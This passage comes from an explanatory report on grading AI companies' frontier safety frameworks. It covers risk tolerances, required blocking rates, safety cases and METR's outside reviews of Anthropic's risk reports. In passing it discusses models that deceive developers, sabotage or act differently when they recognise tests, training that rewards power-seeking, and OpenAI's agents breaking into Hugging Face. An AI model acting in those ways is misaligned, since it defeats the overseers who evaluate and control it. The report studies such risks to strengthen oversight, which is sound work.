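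SaferAI's decision to score only the text of frameworks fits this pattern. It made the scores easier to compare and check, but left out some of the evidence about what companies had done.

Power interprets how auditing spread but doesn't measure how often it fails. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three weaknesses that critics had found in the book. It concentrated on the United Kingdom, it tended to choose cases where the effect was already present, and it didn't explain the mechanism that kept the effect going. The second weakness is the most serious for applying the argument to AI, because examples of audits that drifted can't show how many didn't. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, proposes a mechanism based on the audit trail, and maintains that auditing doesn't inherently undermine the value of the work and may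 add to it. The Korean result is consistent with this, since the hospitals that met checkable criteria on patient care also had fewer deaths.

### How much of this applies to AI

Frontier AI meets both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for management-based regulation. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly, and the technology changes too fast for a regulator to prescribe a fixed set of safeguards. This is a serious argument for frameworks and for grading them. But Coglianese and Lazer also warn that a regulator that can't specify the right safeguards or measure the outcome may have just as much trouble recognising good management.

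Other industries could later check their procedures against outcomes. The Harvard researchers could compare hospitals because about one medical patient in ten died within a month. AI catastrophes are much too rare for this. Even if each of twelve companies had an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them caused one in three years. To rule out an annual risk of one in 1,000 per company with 95% confidence, the twelve companies would need about 250 years without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but each new model may change it.

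Food regulators dealt with a milder version of this problem by measuring something between the procedure and the harm. They sampled meat for Salmonella instead of waiting for people to fall ill. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to defeat a model's safeguards are a similar intermediate measure for AI. But food regulators could also check whether illness fell along with contamination, and it did. Nobody can yet check how much less likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe if it costs ten times as much to jailbreak.

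The small number of AI companies makes research harder and oversight easier. King and Lenox had about 1,500 companies to study and still explained little of the variation between them, so a comparison of twelve frameworks is unlikely to isolate the effect of good procedure. But a regulator could read twelve frameworks closely, which the Department of Agriculture couldn't do with thousands of HACCP plans. Rees's account of nuclear power also suggests that a small industry is easier to discipline. This advantage depends on reviewers understanding the subject. The meat inspectors were in every plant and still couldn't judge the plans.

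The speed of change is harder to overcome. A five-year backlog is already a problem in a meat plant, but Anthropic went through nine versions of its framework in under three years. By the time researchers had enough data to tell whether a procedure worked, companies would probably have rewritten the procedure and replaced the models it covered.

AI companies also have much less proven practice to write down. The FDA publishes a guide to seafood hazards and the controls that work against them. Processors may use other controls if they show scientifically that those are adequate. An inspector who finds that a processor followed the guide has learned something about the safety of the fish, because others have already tested the guide's controls. AI has no comparable list of controls that would keep the risk from a frontier model acceptable, so a developer, like a processor that departs from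 the guide, has to show that its own controls are adequate.

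## Could a rubric test whether the remaining risk is acceptable?

To show that its controls are adequate, a developer has to state how much risk it will accept and give evidence that the risk from its models stays below that level. A rubric could include criteria for both. Researchers have made several such proposals, and they disagree mainly about how much to rely on the resulting numbers.

### Four questions for a framework

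Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that AI companies write as if they understood the dangers of their models much better than they do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the essay in a series that gives its authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. The essay sets four questions that a framework should try to answer:

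1. How likely is the company to overlook a kind of ability that could be dangerous?
2. How likely is it to miss the fact that a model has such an ability?
3. How likely is it to have no adequate safeguard?
4. How much risk is left once every available safeguard is in place?

The second question can matter more than the quality of the safeguards. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that gives it a 10% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe without safeguards, and a 0.1% chance with them. The company applies the safeguards only if its tests detect the ability, and the tests miss it 5% of the time. The overall risk is then about 0.6% per year (0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1%), six times what it would be if the safeguards were always applied. Making the safeguards ten times better would cut the overall risk by only about 14%, while halving the rate of missed detections would cut it by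 about 42%.

Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks, none later than March 2025, and found something to praise in each:

| Framework | Merit | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (March 2025) | Looks for early signs of a dangerous ability, because tests may not reveal all of it | Leaves out persuasion because the company didn't understand it well enough; drops an earlier promise to plan its finances for a pause |
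| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Covers models that might deceive their developers | Relies on automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, with no estimate of how often that would fail |
| OpenAI (December 2023) | Acknowledges that some risks are still unknown | Allows further development of models that the company rates "high" risk even after safeguards |
| Meta (February 2025) | Promises to stop development if the company can't reduce a critical risk | Considers only scenarios that the company can trace and simulate |
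| xAI (draft, February 2025) | Admits that plans for loss of control are unfinished | Makes little allowance for benchmarks that seem reliable but aren't |

None of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for assigning probabilities to its risks. Collman and colleagues also object that several companies treated test results as an upper bound on a model's capabilities, when they are only a lower bound.

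They infer from these gaps that the companies' real plans are inadequate too. They also suspect that companies avoid estimating the total risk because an honest figure would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. The documents alone can't establish either claim, since a company might keep its estimates private or have none that it trusts. But a company that wants outsiders to accept its safeguards has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

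All five companies have since published fuller frameworks, and some of the faults in the table are out of date, but the central complaint has held up better. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers later versions from most of the five and finds that no company had attached a probability to the harm it would tolerate. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, lets the company's leadership accept residual risk but sets no limit on how much. The yearly risk estimates that xAI promised in June 2026 are closer to what Collman and colleagues wanted, but they too have no stated limit.

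SaferAI's paper records several of the reasons developers have given for their caution. Google DeepMind attached no standard of acceptable risk to its thresholds for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) because it considered the thresholds exploratory. Cohere excluded the risk of models acting autonomously because it considered the research immature. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The first two are good reasons to give a wide range instead of a precise figure. The third might persuade a company to accept more risk, but the company would still need some idea of how much more.

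Collman and colleagues expect people to call any published numbers wrong, and they think this would be useful because critics could then argue with the numbers. They would accept a rough guess, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe from unanticipated causes. Even a guess accurate only to within a factor of ten would distinguish a 20% chance of disaster from a 0.2% chance, which would justify very different decisions.

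They believe that building a superintelligence with current methods would most likely lead to disaster, and that preventing almost all catastrophic threats from it would not be enough. A grader who agreed would presumably fail every framework that allowed the work to continue. But a grader who thinks the danger is much smaller could still ask the same four questions.

### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

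*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect an acceptable level of risk to things a company can measure. SaferAI derived its 65 criteria from this proposal.

The company first sets a risk tolerance. It then models how its AI could cause harm and uses the results to choose two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the AI's score on a hacking benchmark. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of successful jailbreaks per month. The company sets the thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another.

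In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must protect it at security level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The score, the level of protection and the tolerated risk depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. A company that can't reach the required level of protection must halt development until it can.

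A company can also divide its total risk tolerance among different dangers. For instance, it might allow more risk from cyberattacks if it wanted its model to be particularly good at programming. Working from a total makes it harder to hide a large overall risk behind several small ones, provided the company counts them all.

If a framework included this chain, graders could check whether the tolerance is reasonable, whether the scenarios are realistic, and whether the required safeguards would reduce the risk enough. Campos and colleagues concede that the links are still difficult to establish with current methods.

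SaferAI scored every company below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Companies often described the harm but not what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what chance of this it would accept. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its protections against misuse had to meet. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 answered queries came close to such a standard, but SaferAI found that no company had properly justified its thresholds by showing that they kept risk within its tolerance.

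A rubric that gives marks for setting a risk tolerance doesn't test adequacy, because a company could earn them while accepting far too much risk. For example, one tolerance that Campos and colleagues use as an illustration is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is clear and includes a probability, but many people who depend on that infrastructure would surely want a lower one. A grader therefore has to judge whether the tolerance is acceptable as well as check that it exists.

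Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk through a democratic process. Until then, they want companies to consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. SaferAI gave almost every company 0% for both.

### Working out a blocking rate

The invented firms compared earlier faced 100 serious attempts a year to use a model for a mass-casualty attack, and each attempt that got past the safeguards had a 2% chance of success. Without safeguards, there would be two successful attacks a year on average. If a regulator tolerates one attack every 100 years, or 0.01 a year, the safeguards can let through at most 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.5% of attempts. They must therefore block at least 99.5%. The general rule is:

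Required blocking rate = 1 − (tolerated attacks per year ÷ (attempts per year × chance of success))

Firm A blocked 99%, so it would fail. The required rate also rises as models improve. If a new model doubled the chance of success to 4%, the firm would have to block 99.75%.

The choice of tolerance makes an enormous difference:

| Tolerated frequency of a successful attack | Attempts the safeguards may let through | Test attacks needed, all blocked |
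|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Once in 100 years | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 20,000 | About 60,000 |
| Once in a million years | 1 in 2 million | About 6 million |

The last column shows how many test attacks would have to fail in a row before testers could be 95% confident that the safeguards met the standard. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real attacks, which is optimistic because real attackers learn from their failures. Testing alone could plausibly show that safeguards meet the first two standards. For the last, a company would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

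The obvious objection is that somebody has to invent the inputs. Suppose experts agree to tolerate one successful attack every 100 years, but think there could be 10 to 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 0.2% to 20% chance of success. Safeguards would have to block anywhere from 50% of attempts, on the most favourable assumptions, to 99.995% on the least favourable. A company under pressure to release a model could choose inputs that made its existing safeguards sufficient, and a grader might not be able to prove the company wrong.

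But a grader can also work backwards from a company's safeguards to the risk it has accepted. On the original assumptions, a company that blocks 95% of attempts has accepted one successful attack every ten years, even if nobody there did the calculation. If the company rejects that figure, it must believe that there will be fewer attempts or that they are less likely to succeed, and the grader can ask why.

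The calculation can settle some cases despite the wide ranges. A company that blocks only 40% of attempts fails even on the most favourable assumptions, and one that blocks 99.999% passes even on the least favourable. For companies in between, the result depends on whose estimates the grader accepts.

### Borrowing a limit from aviation or nuclear power

Some regulators in other industries have set explicit limits on acceptable risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) survey these limits as possible models for AI. Two of them also helped write the rubric with the credibility criterion.

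| Activity and harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation: a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | – |
| UK nuclear power: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances: 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
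| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

The two limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI regulator that wanted to copy another industry's number would still have to choose which industry to copy. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from others, and few had systematically weighed costs and benefits. Shipping regulators were an exception. They used airlines' revenue to measure how much benefit society seemed to expect from aviation for each death, then applied the same ratio to ships. This would be harder for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

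How much risk a limit allows also depends on its unit. One failure per billion flight-hours is equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A hypothetical fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have one such failure every 20 years and still be within the limit. AI has no natural equivalent of a flight-hour. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 per company per year, twelve companies could together create a risk of about 1 in 830 a year. A limit per model would be easier to evade, since a company could release more models.

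Regulators must also decide which harms to add together. Koessler and colleagues describe how the American authorities once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. An AI company that applied the same limit separately to biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would accept about three times that limit overall.

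The period the limit covers is also a choice. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning but would exclude harm from a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the increase in risk that AI causes. They warn that the baseline is unclear. A company could compare its model with a world without advanced AI, or with one where its competitors have already released something similar. If every company chose the second baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

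Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a numerical limit before estimating the risk makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. They say it also allows a regulator to treat different dangers consistently, whereas capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biology might imply very different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

The main argument against such limits is that nobody can estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. There have been too few accidents to learn much from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario into stages and asking different assessors about each one, so that no assessor controls the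 final estimate. However, small biases would still compound. If five assessors each gave two-thirds of the true probability for their own stage, the combined estimate would be less than a seventh of the true probability.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues don't yet want companies to base decisions on numerical limits alone. They recommend that companies use the limits to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to test. But they also think work on the limits should start early because agreeing on them is difficult. Whenever a company releases a model, it has already implicitly decided how much risk is acceptable, and the people who bear the risk have had no say in that decision.

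### What happens when experts try to estimate the risk

A grader who wants better inputs needs a model of how attacks happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building one, from choosing scenarios to combining experts' estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and several co-authors worked at SaferAI.

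They calculated the expected damage per year in each scenario by multiplying four factors:

- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts that each one makes per year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack

They further divided the chance of success into the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as gaining access to a network and running malicious code. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so they multiplied those probabilities too. They first used past attacks and threat reports to estimate each factor for attackers who made little or no use of AI. Then they estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could complete particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks.

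Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers. Each expert considered about 50 combinations of factors and benchmark tasks. Because this took so long, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts and produce estimates across the scenarios.

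In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The size of the increase was much less certain. For ransomware, the human experts' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as Claude's. The experts and Claude largely agreed about probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

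Multiplying the factors makes such disagreements worse. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 81 times too high or too low. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the comparable range would still be about ninefold in each direction.

The human estimates for ransomware were also very lopsided. In the researchers' simulations, a few very bad outcomes pulled the average damage above the damage in at least three-quarters of the runs. A company that compared its expected damage with a tolerance would therefore rely heavily on guesses about rare events, where experts have the least evidence.

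Ransomware should be one of the easier risks to model, since attacks are common and investigators have studied many of them. Nobody has similar records of pandemics caused with AI's help, or of models that escaped human control and did great harm. The study also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI. To estimate residual risk from its results, a company would still have to work out how many attackers its safeguards would stop.

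Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published them so that experts could see where they disagreed and improve the estimates. Knowing where experts disagree already has some practical value. If they agree on the chance that an attack succeeds but not on the number of attackers, for instance, better intelligence about criminal groups would probably narrow the range of estimates more than another test of the AI model.

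### Making some failures decisive

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both average their grades, so a company's good governance can partly make up for its weak safeguards. A pass-or-fail gate would prevent this by requiring a framework to meet a minimum standard on certain criteria before its other merits counted.

Under Campos and colleagues' rule about halting development, a company can't make up for a missing safeguard with good governance. A rubric could apply the same idea. Firm A would then fail for blocking too few attacks, even if it appointed a risk officer or commissioned another compliance audit.

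Setting a gate on existing scores would be less satisfactory. Suppose SaferAI had required at least 25% on both risk treatment, which covers safeguards, and risk analysis. Of the twelve companies, only OpenAI would have passed. Anthropic had the best score for risk treatment (41%) but would have failed on risk analysis (21%). G42, which came third overall, would have fallen one point short on risk treatment. Yet OpenAI's framework was in force when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The gate would have stopped companies from compensating for low scores in these areas, but the scores would still have measured mostly what companies had written.

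A stricter gate wouldn't solve this. If SaferAI had required 50% on risk analysis, every framework would have failed, since even a company at the peer ceiling of 39% would have fallen short. Companies would also have had less reason to make small improvements.

A gate based on residual risk would test the right thing, but it would depend on the same uncertain estimates as the blocking rate. It would be arbitrary to pass a company that blocked 99.6% of attempts and fail one that blocked 99.4% when nobody knew the number of attempts to within a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues warn against strict decision rules and suggest that exceeding a limit could instead require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to test more thoroughly.

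However, averaging scores also requires a judgement about what keeps people safe. SaferAI's equal weights let an extra point for governance make up for a point lost on safeguards, and that trade-off is no better supported than a minimum blocking rate.

British nuclear regulation offers a way to make a gate less arbitrary. Operators whose risk falls between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A rubric could also have a middle category, for frameworks whose adequacy depends on disputed estimates. The grader would fail a company whose safeguards were too weak even on favourable assumptions, pass one whose safeguards were sufficient even on unfavourable ones, and ask the rest for better evidence. A company that hadn't stated a risk tolerance couldn't pass by its own standard, so the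 grader would have to supply one. On SaferAI's findings, the grader would have had to do this for all twelve companies.

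## Would a safety case or an outside review of the evidence settle it?

When estimates disagree about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient, the company has to offer better evidence, and a safety case is a way of setting that evidence out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did. Unlike a safety framework, a safety case makes a claim about one system in one use, and other people can check that claim against the facts about the system.

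*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" here means that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A safety case for a filter

A safety case starts with a claim. An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and evidence supports each of these. The developer also lists what it assumes without proof.

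Consider again an invented firm whose model attracts 100 serious attempts a year at a mass-casualty attack, each with a 2% chance of success if nothing stops it. The firm wants to offer the model on its website behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It claims that for the next six months the model will contribute to successful attacks at a rate of no more than one every 100 years. Its argument has five steps:

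| Step | Evidence | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, there would be about two successful attacks a year | Trials with novices, expert estimates, intelligence about attackers | The trials miss an ability, or there are more attackers than expected |
| The filter stops at least 99.8% of attempts | About 1,500 test attacks, all blocked | Real attackers are more persistent than the testers |
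| Thieves have at most a 0.3% chance per year of stealing the weights | Security audits and staged break-ins | The audits overlook an employee or a supplier |
| No other route to an attack matters | A list of threats that specialists have reviewed | The list is incomplete |
| All this stays true for six months | Monitoring, and rules for reopening the case | The firm upgrades the model, and the old tests no longer apply |

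The filter lets through 0.2% of the attempts, which would lead to 0.004 successful attacks a year. A stolen copy would have no filter, so a 0.3% chance of theft adds another 0.006 (assuming a theft would expose the world to the full two attacks a year). The total is 0.01, the rate the firm claimed.

Suppose the chance of theft is really 1%. Even with a perfect filter, theft would contribute 0.02 attacks a year, twice the limit. A grader who marked filters and security separately might not notice this, but the safety case adds the risks from both together.

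Doubts about the steps also add up. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five steps, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 77% confident in the whole argument. To be 95% confident in the whole, the reviewer would need about 99% confidence in each step. If a step fails, the firm no longer has an argument that the risk is low, though the risk may still be low.

### Checking the procedure or checking the evidence

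A compliance auditor at this firm would check whether testers attacked the filter on schedule and whether the right officer signed the results. The firm could pass with a filter that stopped only 60% of attacks if its framework didn't require a particular rate. A reviewer of the evidence would ask whether the test attacks were realistic enough to support the figure of 99.8%. An audit required by statute can be either a compliance check or a review of the evidence.

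Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has provided for both since version 3.0, the rewrite of February 2026 that also dropped the commitment to pause described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The evidence reviews concern the company's risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. In version 3.4, Anthropic sets these terms for the two kinds of reviewer:

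| | Compliance review | External review of a risk report |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | About once a year | When a heavily redacted report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |
| What the reviewer may see | Not specified | The whole report, except anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons |
| What the reviewer judges | Whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments | Whether the information is sufficient, the reasoning is sound and the key claims are right; how to reduce the risk; whether the public redactions are reasonable |
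| What the reviewer may publish | Not specified | A written report, including criticism of Anthropic, but no confidential information |

Only the external reviewer has to consider adequacy, and nothing in Anthropic's policy lets that reviewer stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the company's board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the board may have finished considering the report before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it is working towards having the outside review come first.

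Outside review is also compulsory only in narrow circumstances. If a model is below the research threshold, Anthropic can redact as much of the report as it likes without needing an outside reviewer, unless the trust asks for one. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. But so far it has invited more scrutiny than these rules require.

### Two reviews of one risk report

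METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, beginning with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its work on Claude Opus 4.6 is especially useful because it reviewed two versions of the same report, in February and March 2026. The report was about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had judged that the model was below the threshold at which its policy required such a report, but wrote one anyway, explaining that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

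The report works much like a safety case. Anthropic claimed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It examined eight ways sabotage might happen, made four general claims about the model's goals and abilities, and listed the assumptions that must hold for its conclusion to apply to similar future models. METR reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, as well as a draft of Anthropic's own critical review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

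METR agreed with the main claim. Of the 15 claims it rated in March, it agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. But it found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of the 15, so it sometimes accepted a conclusion it didn't think Anthropic had properly supported.

METR had two major objections. The first was that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it than in real use. The second was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR didn't expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. The first step in the invented safety case has the same weakness, and every later step depends on having measured the model's abilities correctly.

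METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its verdict if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release wouldn't have this reassurance. It is also fairly weak, because even a model with a worrying chance of causing a catastrophe over a year would probably get through its first few weeks without a major incident.

Private access did change some of METR's ratings, because it gave METR information that wasn't in the public report. METR was at first significantly concerned that Anthropic hadn't given enough information about whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them, which people had given a basic check. METR reduced its concern to minor. In another exchange, Anthropic admitted that one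 of its published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's abilities. METR became slightly less worried about those abilities but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

Another difference between the two reviews suggests that Anthropic improved its argument. In February, METR objected that Anthropic's account of how a model might acquire dangerous goals concentrated on one stage of training, although such goals could plausibly arise in others. The March review doesn't include that objection, and METR's rating of the claim rose from "mostly agree" to "agree". The two major objections and the overall verdict stayed the same. METR also asked again for Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, because Anthropic's safeguards might not protect a competitor.

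### When METR disagreed about a threshold

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According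 to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic also seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Both conclusions can be true, since a threshold is supposed to trigger stronger protections before the danger is high. A company that is late to recognise that a model has crossed a threshold may avoid harm once, but it will have less time to prepare for the next model.

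Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that the review made a difference, but Anthropic had all the same data and newer models to consider, so it might have reached this view without METR.

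The disclosure may not even require outside review, because Anthropic's rule applies to reports on a model that has crossed the threshold, and the disclosure was about the company's research as a whole.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the explanation for the 80% figure, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. This is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a large financial interest in how investors saw its risks.

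METR also published its verdict on the July models late, 113 days after the date the verdict applied to. By then, METR had seen data on three internal models that were better than anything Anthropic had released.

### Who chooses the reviewer

The value of an outside review depends on how free the reviewer is to criticize the developer, and developers choose their own reviewers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

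On independence, Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's policy excludes any reviewer who has a financial interest in the company, or who is related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there, but it doesn't exclude friends. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewer.

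METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News, so the usual complaint that auditors are paid by the companies they audit applies less to it. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. A reviewer that depends on such access has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it.

The right to block publication could matter more. In October 2026, METR published a shorter review of the August report's section on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its feedback. But a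 reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism before the company sees it, and nobody outside could tell. The terms were also more restrictive than Anthropic's policy for full external reviews, which lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

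This announcement came a month after Gyges wrote, and it partly answers the objection about independence. The other two objections still apply, because six people are a small team to follow a whole company's research, and Anthropic made the arrangement voluntarily.

METR is unusually open about the conditions it works under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. It scored each report 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it disclosed various facts about the evaluation. The average was 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 0.35 for what access and resources they had. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on selection and payment, and the three exceptions were developers' own papers. Several of the 17 were by METR, so its 2026 reviews are a clear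 improvement. The scores measure disclosure and not the quality of the evaluations, but readers can't judge how much to trust a reassuring result if they don't know what the evaluator could see.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, and they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

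*The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the official inquiry he led, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

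According to the inquiry, the Nimrod's independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, supported the safety case without having read BAE Systems' reports. Appointing an outsider therefore isn't enough if the outsider doesn't examine the evidence. METR's individual ratings of 15 claims are much better evidence of a real challenge than a signature would be, because readers can see where METR disagreed.

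METR relied partly on weeks of uneventful use, which is somewhat like believing that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The difference is that METR stated openly how much this evidence mattered to its verdict and kept looking for faults in the argument.

One remedy is to have a second team write the strongest case that the system is dangerous, and to make the original authors answer it in the same document. In the invented example, that team might claim that the chance of theft was 1%, not 0.3%, and the firm would have to show why the team was wrong or abandon its own conclusion. Anthropic already does some of this. It promises in its policy to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", and it showed METR its internal critics' draft. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would at least remind authors to look for risks.

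Another option is to give the decision to someone who can refuse. Britain's nuclear regulator can withhold permission if it finds an operator's safety case unconvincing, so the operator has to convince someone who gains nothing from the plant's opening. Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning in its own policy, which says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine which of their safety arguments are adequate. A regulator with this power would need staff who could judge the evidence, and it would sometimes delay a safe model because the developer had argued its case badly. It would also have to choose a risk tolerance, but it could apply the same one to every company.

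### Safety cases during training

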